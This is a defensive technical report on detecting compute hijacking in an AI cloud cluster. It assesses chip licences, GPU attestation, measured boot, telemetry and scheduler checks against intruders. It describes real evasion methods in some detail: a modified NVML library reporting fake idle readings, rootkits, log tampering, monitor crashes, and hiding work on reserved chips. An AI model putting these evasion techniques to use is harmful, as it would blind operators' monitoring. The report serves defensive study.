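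Of the four kinds of licence, only this one could keep the host-level intruder in the example off the 200 idle chips, because a program started without going through the scheduler would have no licence. The failed attempts could also serve as an alarm if the chips recorded them and someone checked the records.

A job-level intruder with a customer's stolen key would do better. A cloud provider handles far too many jobs for a regulator to sign each one by hand, so software would have to issue the licences, and it would issue one for any job submitted with a valid key. A management-level intruder might control that software. The value of a job licence therefore depends on how the operator approves jobs, which the later section on guarantees about the work itself discusses.

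### Refusing to renew a licence

Licensing also lets the issuer respond to misuse by withholding the next licence. Petrie considers a regulator whose inspectors find that chips are missing. Refusing to renew those chips' licences harms only whoever now has the chips. But in a hijack, the lawful operator and the intruder use the same cluster. Cutting off the whole example cluster would stop the 614 chips doing customers' work as well as the intruder's 200.

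The issuer could cut off only the 200 affected chips if it knew which ones they were. But someone would have to find the intruder first, and an operator who knows which machines are affected can disconnect them without the issuer's help. An intruder who still had a stolen key could also start again on the 210 idle chips.

Refusing to renew a licence also takes effect slowly, because a chip keeps working until it has spent its current allowance. A seven-day hijack could easily be over before a 30-day licence ran out. With daily licences, a refusal would take effect sooner, but the operator would need to reach the issuer every day. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days so that a cluster can survive a network failure. However, an intruder could also keep working for the same number of days after a refusal.

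Restarting the chips would shorten the wait, since in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its unspent allowance when it powers off. This also means that an intruder with host-level access could sabotage the operator by repeatedly restarting the servers, using up the stored licences and leaving the chips unable to run.

### Limits on cluster size and bandwidth

Other restrictions would limit what an intruder could do with stolen chips, even if nobody learned of the theft. RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal, as Ansari describes it, would let chips exchange data at high speed only within a group authorised in advance. A related proposal, which grew out of a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, would keep traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte a second.

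These limits work because chips that train a model together must keep combining their results. For a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stored at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 20 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte a second. Ordinary training methods need such an exchange at every step, and a run can have many thousands of steps.

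If each authorised group were a single server, the intruder's 200 chips would form 25 groups of eight, which would make it much harder to train a large model. Mining would be unaffected, as would running any trained model that fits on one server. But a provider that rents out clusters for training would have asked for larger groups, and if all 1,024 chips belonged to one group, the intruder would have the same fast connections as the customers.

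New training methods further weaken bandwidth limits. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes another restriction, model locking. Chips would encrypt a model's parameters during training, and using the model outside an authorised setting would require a key from an oversight body. An intruder who trained a model on the 200 chips couldn't take away a usable copy, but might be able to run it there while their access lasted.

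### Objections to remote disabling

Much of the opposition to licensing concerns the power to switch off chips from a distance. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to unlock users' communications. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. He also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

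Petrie's designs address part of the security objection. They have no "off" command for a hacker to send, because a chip stops only when it lacks a new permission. The key on the chip is public, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it. To guard against theft of the issuer's private key, Petrie would require several independent parties to sign and would use different keys for different batches of chips. Backups of the private key in several places would guard against its destruction, which would otherwise disable the chips permanently. The Clipper comparison is also loose, because Clipper exposed what users wrote, while a licence issuer would control only whether a chip runs.

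An attacker without the key could still stop every chip that depended on the issuer's service by cutting off that service for longer than the licences last. Petrie suggests delivering licences by satellite or on physical storage devices in an emergency, which would reduce the danger but not remove it. The parking-brake objection has no technical answer, because the scheme exists to give someone other than the owner the power to stop the chip.

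Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disabling political, because many states would find it unacceptable for one authority to hold such leverage over them. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before chips are disabled, but nobody has worked one out in detail. Even the suspicion of a backdoor can cause trouble for a chipmaker. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained one, which the company denied.

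Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes making security features voluntary and rewarding their use. The proposal builds on the US rules of early 2025. A company in certain countries could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without an individual export licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved features such as offline licensing. Burga argues that a blanket requirement could force chipmakers to adopt mechanisms that aren't ready. He would not rely on any of these mechanisms in China or Russia, because the state might try to defeat them. Foster's plan would go further and make the licence check a condition of using any advanced chip. Nvidia's November 2026 safeguards, as described in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, contain no such condition.

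## Remote attestation and what it proves

Location checks and on-chip licences depend on a genuine chip running unaltered firmware, which remote attestation lets a distant party check. The device sends a signed statement identifying itself and its loaded software, and a verifier compares this with what it expects. Nvidia describes the result as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Attestation provides good evidence of whether a GPU is authentic and its firmware unmodified. But a hijacked chip isn't operating as its owner intended, and whether attestation can reveal this depends on what the device signs.

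### From a fused key to a verdict

Nvidia publishes only some details of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU. The process begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each chip. According to Nertney (2023), in the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key.

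A chain of five certificates gives a verifier reason to believe that a key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. Each certificate is a signed statement identifying what a public key belongs to. In order, the certificates cover the key that signs reports, the individual chip, Nvidia's factory provisioning, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. The server's driver supplies the upper part of the chain, and a compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own stored copy. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

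The chip signs its reports with an attestation key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The chip certifies the attestation key with its fused key.

As in a location check, the verifier sends a fresh random number, here of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in its answer. In simplified form, the report is

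report = Sign_K(n, v, m₁, m₂, …, m₆₄)

where K is the attestation key, n is the random number and v identifies the versions of the driver and start-up firmware. Each of the 64 measurements, m₁ to m₆₄, contains a hash of a component or setting. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the original changes.

The verifier uses v to look up the reference values that Nvidia publishes and signs for each release, then compares them with the measurements. It should also have a rule about which versions to accept, since genuine but outdated firmware can match the reference values for its own release. The check fails if any measurement differs. If all match, the operator can mark the GPU as ready for work. When the chip runs in its protected mode, Nvidia leaves this step to the user or the management software.

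Reference values are not always complete. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for protected AI workloads, used an open-source verifier that didn't recognise all of the H200's measurements, so the unknown ones were skipped. That was reasonable in a speed test, but a production verifier that did the same would leave some components unchecked.

A failed attestation check does not prove tampering. On some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200), technicians repair the memory by permanently switching off a faulty channel. This changes the measurements, and Nvidia warns that with certain driver versions the chip may then fail attestation even though it works normally.

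### Supported chips and modes

Nvidia developed GPU attestation largely for confidential computing, which means running work in a hardware-protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. Nvidia first sold this feature with its Hopper GPUs, so the A100s that the ShadowRay attackers looked for, which are one generation older, don't support it.

A Hopper GPU has three protection settings. With protection off, it works like an ordinary GPU. With protection on, it encrypts data entering and leaving the chip and disables the counters that measure a program's performance. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. This mode shows up in the attestation report, according to the software engineering magazine ACM Queue.

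The protected area on the GPU works with one on the server's main processor, usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software version of a whole computer, and it lets one server host several customers. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 for protected containers, which are packaged programs that run inside a confidential virtual machine. One confidential virtual machine can use several B200s, or several H100s or H200s in a special mode. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* covers confidential computing on the newer Rubin generation.

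Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the processor and GPU together. It verifies the processor's evidence itself and passes the evidence from up to eight GPUs to Nvidia, so the example cluster would need one request for each of its 128 servers. Intel warns that checking only the GPU doesn't give complete protection, because the processor decides what data and commands the GPU receives.

Operators who don't use confidential computing can still attest some GPUs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, runs attestation daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper.

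### Four meanings of attestation

People use "attestation" for at least four different claims, and current products support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Do today's products sign it? |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | Yes, with a key that traces back to Nvidia |
| Its firmware and driver are unmodified | Yes for the firmware; GPU attestation does not check the driver directly |
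| The server loaded this virtual machine or container | Yes for a confidential virtual machine, whose launch the processor measures; containers depend on the setup |
| Only this work ran, for an authorised person | No |

GPU attestation may not detect a modified driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its own fuses and start-up firmware, and of the firmware that the driver sends it, but can't measure the driver itself, which runs on the server's processor. This is one user's test, but it fits the way the system works.

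Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a system for containers in which a verifier checks evidence from the protected machine before releasing a secret, such as the key to an encrypted program or model. An intruder who loaded different software would not receive the key. This check protects the customer's model but not the operator's computing time, because a cryptocurrency miner doesn't need the customer's secrets.

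No current product in this documentation provides a signed claim that only authorised work ran. The latest version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines 31 items that an attestation result can contain for each GPU, including its hardware model, firmware version and certificate status. None of them identifies a program, a job or the person who submitted it. The wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, from the internet standards body IETF, lists reference values for GPU drivers, start-up firmware, network cards and switches, all Nvidia's own components. A verifier therefore has a list of approved firmware but no list of approved work, which it would need to detect a hijack.

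*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats the verification of workload code as an open research problem, even on a chip with trustworthy system software. The verifier would have to work out what a program does when its author may have disguised it. The proposed monitoring is aimed at thousands of chips used for months, so a system built to that specification might not cover 200 chips used for a week.

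### Attesting the example cluster

If the Malaysian provider had Blackwell chips and attested all 1,024 of them every day, it would collect 7,168 reports during the hijacked week, 1,400 of them from chips the intruder was using.

If the intruder has job-level access, all of these reports should pass, because the chips are genuine, they run Nvidia's firmware, and nothing in the signed report depends on which job is running. As with location checks, the total variation distance between reports from honest and hijacked weeks is therefore zero. In practice, checks may be much less frequent than daily, since Nvidia describes attestation in confidential computing as "typically a one-time startup event".

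An intruder with host-level access can change more of the system, but has little reason to change what the GPU measures. Replacing the GPU's firmware would be difficult, because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The ShadowRay attackers did not need to replace it, because neither their disguised miner nor the login key they added would alter the GPU's measurements.

A modified driver could be more damaging because monitoring tools get their GPU readings through the driver, so an intruder who controls it may be able to make a busy chip look idle. The forum user's experience suggests the GPU would still pass attestation. Intel's combined check could expose the change if the driver were part of the measured virtual machine, but on an ordinary server the operator would need to measure the server's own software.

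### Measured boot

Measured boot extends the idea of attestation to the whole server. Each stage of the start-up process hashes the next before running it, and a separate security chip adds the result to a running total:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here R is the value held in the security chip, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to R but cannot set it to a chosen value, so it can't remove a component already recorded. To hide an altered component, an attacker would need to find a different input that gives the same final value, which is infeasible with a good hash function. The security chip signs R together with a verifier's random number, just as the GPU signs its own measurements.

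Secure boot, which Nertney describes as part of preparing a server for confidential computing, stops software without a valid signature from starting, whereas measured boot records whatever starts. Measured boot can therefore reveal software that has a valid signature but isn't the version the operator installed.

On the example cluster, measured boot would expose changes to the server's start-up firmware, kernel (the operating system's core) and boot settings. It would also expose a modified GPU driver if the measurements included the driver. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar signed measurements for network cards and switches, which could reveal altered firmware elsewhere in the server.

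The operator can detect these changes only when a server restarts. If each server restarts once every 30 days, a given server has a 7 in 30 chance of restarting during the week-long hijack. If the intruder has altered the kernel on all 25 servers that hold the stolen chips, and the restarts are independent, the chance that at least one restarts that week is over 99 per cent. The operator could then catch the intruder if the alteration survives the restart and someone checks the report.

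An intruder who changes nothing in the start-up process doesn't alter the boot measurements, no matter how many servers restart. Measured boot alone doesn't cover programs that start later or in-memory changes to running software.

Some operating systems can continue measuring after start-up by hashing each program as it loads. This could catch a miner disguised as a system service, because the hash depends on the file's contents rather than its name. The operator would still need a list of permitted programs. A company that runs the same ten programs every day could keep one, but a cloud provider's customers regularly bring new software. Even an ordinary update changes a program's hash, so an unfamiliar hash would often belong to legitimate software.

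### When an approved program serves the wrong person

Suppose the provider permits only a fixed set of programs, one of which is Ray. The server starts a container with an unmodified copy of Ray, the processor signs the measurement, and the verifier confirms that it matches. If the provider has left Ray open to the internet, an intruder can submit a mining program, as in the ShadowRay campaign. The attestation remains accurate because the server did load the approved software.

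Any program that runs code supplied by its users has the same weakness as Ray, including the Python interpreter on which much AI work depends. The launch measurement covers the interpreter but not the scripts it later receives. To catch unauthorised code this way, operators have to measure the scripts too or allow only programs that can't run new scripts.

A narrower program limits the damage from a stolen customer key. If the approved container only answers questions using one language model, an intruder can't use it to mine cryptocurrency or train another model. The intruder can still send the model queries at the customer's expense, and the container's hash will be the same whoever sends them. Linking jobs to the people who submit them requires something beyond measuring software, such as signed job approvals.

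In confidential computing, the customer usually checks the operator's machine through remote attestation before sending data to it. If an intruder has taken over the customer's account, the check still works correctly, but it assures the intruder that the hardware is genuine.

### The double effect of confidential computing

Confidential computing was designed to protect a customer from whoever controls the server, including a host-level intruder. Normally, the software that manages virtual machines can read all of the server's and the GPU's memory. With confidential computing on, it can't read the customer's virtual machine or the data in the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested part of this protection by trying to read an H100's control registers, the small storage locations through which software manages the chip. With protection on, 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero, and 1,042 of about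 4.2 million returned other values.

In the example, an intruder who controlled the servers might therefore be unable to read the models that customers were running on the 614 busy chips. This matters because theft of a customer's model may cost more than the stolen computing time. The design wouldn't protect the 410 idle chips, because no customer's protected machine is using them. It also isn't meant to stop an intruder from switching machines off or denying customers access.

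The slowdown from confidential computing need not deter operators. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed when running language models, and 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight GPUs. With standard settings, the loss could be 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to test the results.

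Published attacks on protected hardware often need physical access to the machine, which a dishonest owner has and a remote intruder usually lacks. An owner who breaks the protection might be able to produce false evidence for an export-control regulator. A hijacker who submits jobs has little need to fake evidence, since the true evidence already passes. Remote attacks are still a concern, because a host-level intruder might exploit a flaw that the operator hasn't patched. Gu and colleagues cite many flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines, spanning a wide range of attack methods.

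The same barrier also hides what an intruder is doing. An intruder with a stolen customer account could start 25 protected virtual machines, each with the eight GPUs of one server. The provider would see a known customer renting 200 GPUs, and its administrators could not inspect the machines' memory to see what was running. Nertney explains that the GPU disables its performance counters in this mode because they could reveal information about the customer's work. Without them, the operator is less able to recognise a miner or an unauthorised training run.

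If the intruder instead logs in to a machine that the customer has already started, there may be no new launch measurement. The intruder is then on the customer's side of the barrier between the protected machine and its host. The customer could find the unfamiliar program by examining the machine from within, but the operator would need the customer's help to do so.

Gu and colleagues found that the server could still detect, from outside the protected machine, when it sent certain commands to the GPU, and could sometimes estimate the size of a data transfer from how long it took. This information might help an operator investigate, but leaking it also puts honest customers at risk, and the researchers recommend closing the leaks.

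Power consumption is a more dependable sign. Asad and Grunseid found that protection left the GPUs' energy use unchanged or slightly lower, so a chip working hard inside a protected machine should still draw far more power than an idle one. In the example, the provider could see that 200 more chips than usual were busy, but not what they were doing.

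## Usage logs and whether they can be trusted

Telemetry means readings such as power, temperature and utilisation, collected while a chip runs. Location checks and firmware attestation measure things that a hijack doesn't change, but an intruder who puts idle chips to work changes their telemetry at once. Operators already collect these readings for maintenance and billing. But most of the readings come from software on the server that holds the chip, and a host-level intruder controls that server.

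### From the chip to the dashboard

A GPU contains sensors and counters that measure its power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. It also counts the bytes it exchanges with the server's processor and with neighbouring GPUs. The best-known reading, utilisation, is the share of a short sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip. Management tools can also list those programs, but the list comes from the driver, not from a counter on the chip.

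A reading usually takes this route:

1. A sensor or counter on the GPU produces a value.
2. The driver, running inside the server's operating system, fetches it.
3. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML), a file of ready-made functions on the server, gets the value from the driver and returns it to any program that asks. Engineers who type the command nvidia-smi see figures that came through NVML.
4. A monitoring program on the same server, called a host agent, collects the values. Many agents use Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which gets many of its own readings through NVML.
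5. The agent sends the values to a database elsewhere, and a dashboard turns them into graphs.

The GPU doesn't sign the readings it reports, so whoever receives them can't check whether something on the server has altered them. But if the monitoring agent sends readings every minute, an intruder who takes over the server at noon can't alter those sent that morning.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, works this way. Its agent runs on the operator's server and streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to its README (Nvidia, 2026), the agent builds on an open-source monitor called GPUd and covers the server's processor, memory, disks and network as well as its GPUs. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* lists DCGM among the software the agent requires.

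Nvidia's list of the data that the agent collects includes each machine's network addresses, last restart time, driver version and GPU serial numbers. The recurring readings include temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, link traffic, total energy consumed and the share of time that particular circuits inside the GPU are active. Nvidia recommends DCGM's power figure for "a single authoritative power reading for policy and billing". The list does not include the names of programs, jobs or users.

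In the example cluster, Fleet Intelligence would show 200 more busy chips than usual, but not whose work they were doing. Nvidia presents the service as independent of the customer's scheduler, which makes it easier to install but leaves it without a list of authorised jobs. Customers can set their own alerts, and a provider that had set one for low utilisation would see fewer alerts during the hijack, because the intruder would be keeping 200 otherwise idle chips busy.

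Nvidia originally described the service as optional software that customers could install themselves. Martin reports that the announcement of 30 November 2026 made it compulsory for specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States, though it remains free. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia intends to use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during Bureau of Industry and Security inspections. The company also plans to carry out its own physical inspections after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties will apply.

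TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a precise method for checking location. It points out that the 100,000 figure measures how widely customers have installed the service, not how well it works against diversion. The figure also doesn't show how well the service works against hijacking. Still, the requirement would give many providers a continuous, off-site record of how busy their chips are, which some may not have had before.

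### A falsified management library

An intrusion in late October 2026 showed how easily an intruder with access to the host can corrupt this record. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, calls the activity REF3364, and *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises its findings.

The intruders entered through an exposed Ray job agent, a component that accepts jobs for a machine, much as the ShadowRay attackers had. Their first jobs ran nvidia-smi and sent a list of the victim's GPUs to an outside server. Another job opened a remote command line, which they used to add their own login key. Once they had root access, they installed SANSAR, a control program that receives commands over the anonymity network Tor and starts one miner for CPUs and another for GPUs.

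They also installed two tools to hide their activity. A rootkit, which is malicious code inside the operating system's kernel, hid the intruders' programs, folders and network connections. A modified NVML wrapper intercepted requests from monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi and falsified the results. It reported utilisation as 0 per cent, filtered the list of programs using the GPU, and replaced temperature and power readings with random values of 36 to 46 °C and 100 to 200 watts.

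An engineer who suspected a problem and ran nvidia-smi would have seen an apparently idle GPU. A second tool that used the same library wouldn't have helped. GPU attestation wouldn't have exposed the hijacking either.

The same weakness should affect any agent that reads through a falsified copy of NVML. Fleet Intelligence is exposed in principle, because it takes most of its GPU readings from DCGM, which relies on NVML for many of them. But the account of REF3364 doesn't mention Fleet Intelligence, and nobody appears to have published a test of its agent on a server with a falsified NVML. DCGM collects some of its finer activity readings by another route, and these might remain correct. Since the agent's code is open, a researcher could test this with one GPU server.

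The false readings in this case were also crude. A real GPU warms and cools gradually, so a temperature that jumps between 36 and 46 °C from one reading to the next is suspicious in itself. The intruders might also have overlooked other readings. Nvidia's list includes each GPU's total energy use, and if the wrapper didn't alter that total, it would have kept climbing at several hundred watts while the power reading stayed below 200. Memory use or clock speed might also have contradicted the reported zero. These checks take the operator little effort, but they depend on the intruder being careless. An intruder who recorded a day of readings from an idle GPU and replayed them would leave few contradictions.

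Measured boot is more likely to catch the rootkit. The intruders stored it in the boot image, the file from which the server starts its operating system, so that it would reload after a restart. If the operator's boot measurements cover that file, the next restart produces a value that doesn't match the expected one. The NVML wrapper loads later, as an ordinary library, so measured boot alone would miss it.

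### Crashed monitors and borrowed names

An attacker can also interfere with monitoring without breaking into the server. DCGM Exporter is an Nvidia tool that reads a server's GPUs and publishes the results on a web page for other software to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in it, CVE-2026-47483, which Nvidia rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity in a July 2026 security bulletin. Some installations also publish debugging pages that keep a request open for as long as the visitor chooses. Without a password, anyone can send enough of these requests at once to use up the exporter's memory and crash it.

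Researchers at Lava, who found the flaw, scanned the internet between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers publishing readings from over 12,000 GPUs. About a quarter of those servers also offered the debugging pages. None required a login. At one cloud provider, Voltage Park, customers, not the provider, had set up all 71 of the exposed exporters.

In the example, an outsider could use these pages to see which of the Malaysian provider's GPUs were idle before choosing which to attack, and then to crash the exporters on the 25 chosen servers. Lava's findings concern lost readings, not false ones, and a gap is easier to notice than a false zero that looks plausible. Exporter crashes on 25 servers within an hour would warrant investigation, though operators who treat missing data as a nuisance may just restart the exporters.

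Other records have the same weakness as GPU readings. In May 2026, the security company Group-IB identified a cryptocurrency mining campaign whose operators got in through a trusted third party's connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) reports that after gaining root access, the operators stopped using it because security teams watch root closely. Instead, they used a Linux setting that lets root become another user without a password to act as several ordinary employees or account holders.

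The intruders stopped the main logging services and altered the login records. Their miner ran under the names of legitimate programs and deleted its own file after starting, so an ordinary disk scan would find nothing. They also scheduled tasks under other users' accounts to reinstall the miner if somebody cleaned up only root's account. The miner ran on CPUs, and the report doesn't mention GPUs, but the method doesn't depend on the kind of chip. On a shared research cluster, the list of running programs would show the intruder's work under a real colleague's name.

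Group-IB recommends sending logs in real time to an outside system that intruders can't alter. This preserves the entries made before the takeover, which might include a record of the intruder gaining root access, but later entries could still be false.

### Evidence from outside the server

To catch a host-level intruder, the operator needs readings that the server's operating system doesn't handle. Four sources could supply them.

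| Source | What it measures | Who could falsify it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings signed by the chip | Activity counted inside the GPU | Someone who breaks the firmware or extracts the key | No |
| The server's management controller | Power and temperature | Someone who takes over the controller | Yes |
| Rack power meters | Electricity drawn by a rack or a single server | Someone who reaches the meters' network | Yes |
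| Network switches | Traffic volume and addresses | Someone who controls the switches | Yes |

The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board that works even when the server is off. On many GPU servers, it can read the accelerators' power and temperature over its own wiring, without the driver or NVML. Nvidia's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* requires a dedicated network for these controllers, so their readings needn't pass through the server's operating system. But on many servers, the operating system's administrator can send commands to the controller, sometimes including one that creates a new account on it. An intruder with root access may therefore take over the controller too, unless the operator restricts that connection.

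Nvidia's data-centre management software, NICo, takes this caution further. Its stated principles include "The machine is untrustworthy", and it does all its monitoring from outside the machine. One reason is that a paying customer may control a server's whole operating system, just as a host-level intruder would. Fleet Intelligence runs inside the operating system, where it can collect far more detail. A provider could reasonably use both and compare their results.

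A power meter gives less detail, but its readings are hard to fake. Suppose a busy accelerator draws 600 watts and an idle one 100 (Nvidia rates the fastest H100s at up to 700). The intruder's 200 chips then use an extra 100 kilowatts, or 16,800 kilowatt-hours over the week. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, this adds less than $1,700 to the electricity bill, little more than a hundredth of what the computing time is worth, so an accountant probably wouldn't notice.

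The building's meter shows the accelerators' total draw rising from about 409 to 509 kilowatts. But at the standard deviation of 10 percentage points assumed earlier, normal changes in customer use move the total by about 51 kilowatts from week to week. The meter is therefore no better than the weekly load figure, which could catch the hijack only with frequent false alarms.

A meter on each server is far more useful. The eight GPUs in a hijacked server draw about 4.8 kilowatts, compared with 0.8 kilowatts when idle. If the intruder has installed the REF3364 wrapper, software on the server will report an average of about 150 watts per GPU, or 1.2 kilowatts in total. The operator would have to subtract the power that fans, memory and processors use, but it can measure that when the server is idle. The fans are unlikely to explain a remaining gap of 3.6 kilowatts. The mismatch also shows that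 somebody has falsified the software's readings, which the meter's readings alone could not show.

An intruder who spread the work across many servers would be harder to detect. Two hundred chips spread across all 128 servers would be one or two per server, adding about 0.8 kilowatts to an average GPU power draw of 3.2 kilowatts per server. That is still an increase of about a quarter, but to notice it the operator would need a good estimate of how much power the customers' jobs should draw.

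The REF3364 rootkit hid connections from the server's own list, but the intruder's messages still had to pass through a switch. A connection that appears in the switch's records but not in the server's list is strong evidence of a rootkit. The connection's destination is weaker evidence, because REF3364 used software that disguises Tor traffic and the Group-IB intruders made their mining traffic resemble that of a web application. Traffic volume may not reveal mining either, since mining needs little communication, but training a model across 25 servers would produce very heavy traffic between them.

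### Readings signed by the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the GPU itself. It already signs measurements of its firmware, and in principle it could sign a usage report in the same way:

report = Sign_K(n, s, A, E)

K and n are the attestation key and the verifier's random number, as in the firmware report. The new items are a serial number s that rises with each report, the chip's total active time A and its total energy use E. The server would only pass the report on, so a fake driver or library couldn't change it without invalidating the signature.

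Running totals are better than snapshots for this purpose. Suppose the intruder blocks every report from the 200 chips for seven days and then leaves. In each chip's next report, A is 168 hours higher than in the last one, so the operator can still work out what happened, though late. The totals have to survive a restart, but DCGM's existing energy total resets whenever the driver reloads, and a host-level intruder can reload it at will. Storing the total permanently on the chip has the same difficulty as storing licence serial numbers in Petrie's design.

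On-chip metering is partly ready. Operators already rely on usage counters every day, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a signing key, but the firmware to sign the counters' readings and keep a lasting total is missing. Nvidia describes signatures for Fleet Intelligence's integrity checks but not for its usage readings. The cycle counter in Petrie's licensing design might not be enough, because a meter for detecting hijacks has to distinguish busy time from idle time.

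Only Nvidia could supply such firmware, and it would have to decide how the meter should work in confidential-computing mode, which turns off performance counters to protect customers. A total of active hours reveals much less than those counters do, so metering may be compatible with protecting customers, but a customer might still object to a record of when its models were running.

### Matching the readings to the scheduler's record

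Trustworthy readings show only that a chip was busy. The operator also has to know whether it should have been, and the obvious way to check is to compare the readings with the scheduler's job records. In the example cluster, the result of that comparison depends on how the intruder got in.

| How the intruder works | Busy chips in the readings | Busy chips the scheduler explains | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
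| Outside the scheduler, true readings | 814 | 614 | 200 |
| Outside the scheduler, falsified readings | 614 | 614 | 0 |
| As a job under a real customer's name | 814 | 814 | 0 |
| As a job with a forged approval | 814 | 814 | 0 |

In the first row, usage logging works as intended. The readings show 79.5 per cent utilisation, but the scheduler accounts for only 60 per cent. If the operator compares the two every hour, it learns of the hijack after losing about 200 GPU-hours instead of 33,600.

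Comparing usage with reservations chip by chip works better than comparing totals, because customers often reserve more chips than they keep busy. Suppose customers have reserved 717 chips and are using 614, while an intruder is using another 200. The total of 814 busy chips exceeds the reservations by only 97. But each GPU has its own identifier, so the operator can look for chips that are working without a reservation. This check finds all 200 if the intruder is using unreserved chips. An intruder who knew about the check could hide on the 103 idle reserved chips, but would have to slow down or leave when the customers returned.

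Some unreserved chips will be busy for innocent reasons, such as an engineer's test or a periodic health check. These false alarms needn't be a serious problem. If one idle chip-hour in a hundred looked busy for such reasons, the cluster's 410 idle chips would produce about 690 suspicious chip-hours a week, scattered among many chips. The hijack adds 33,600 chip-hours a week by running continuously on the same 200 chips.

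The second row is the REF3364 case, where only evidence from outside the server helps. If each server had a power meter, the operator could replace the false readings with the meter's figures and recover most of the missing 200.

A false scheduler record can also help the operator detect an intruder. CyberScoop reports that attackers in the ShadowRay campaign hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. This would mislead an operator who looked only at Ray, but comparing Ray's figures with accurate readings from the chips would reveal that chips Ray showed as idle were busy. An intruder would be harder to detect if the record showed the chips as busy with legitimate work.

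A stolen customer key does that, and even independent meter readings would match the log. The remaining evidence is the customer's bill, which grows by 4,800 GPU-hours a day, or roughly $14,000 to $19,000 at the A100 prices quoted earlier. A customer who normally rents 20 chips would see eleven times the usual usage on the first day if they checked. One who rents several hundred might mistake the increase for a busy week, and if invoices go out monthly, the intruder could be gone before the customer sees one.

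An intruder with management-level access can label the job as internal testing, so that no customer receives a charge to dispute. The readings would match the record, so the operator would have to ask its engineers whether any of them had run a week-long test on 200 chips.

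## Telling an intruder's job from an honest one

When an intruder's job matches the scheduler's record, the operator can still examine the work itself. From here on, we assume that every reading is true, whether it comes from the chip or from a meter outside the server. The readings give a good idea of what kind of job a chip is running, because training, inference and mining load the hardware in different ways. They are much less useful for working out whose job it is.

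### How readings give away the kind of work

In a large training run, all the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a cycle of about a second, with power falling by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronised, the cycle is visible even in a whole building's power draw. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model using a smaller dataset, has a similar but slower cycle.

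Inference has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly and the serving software keeps changing which requests a chip processes together. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), inference power use also varies with demand over longer periods, while training can hold thousands of accelerators near their rated power for days or months. Mining differs from both in that its chips exchange almost no data with one another but send regular messages to a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards.

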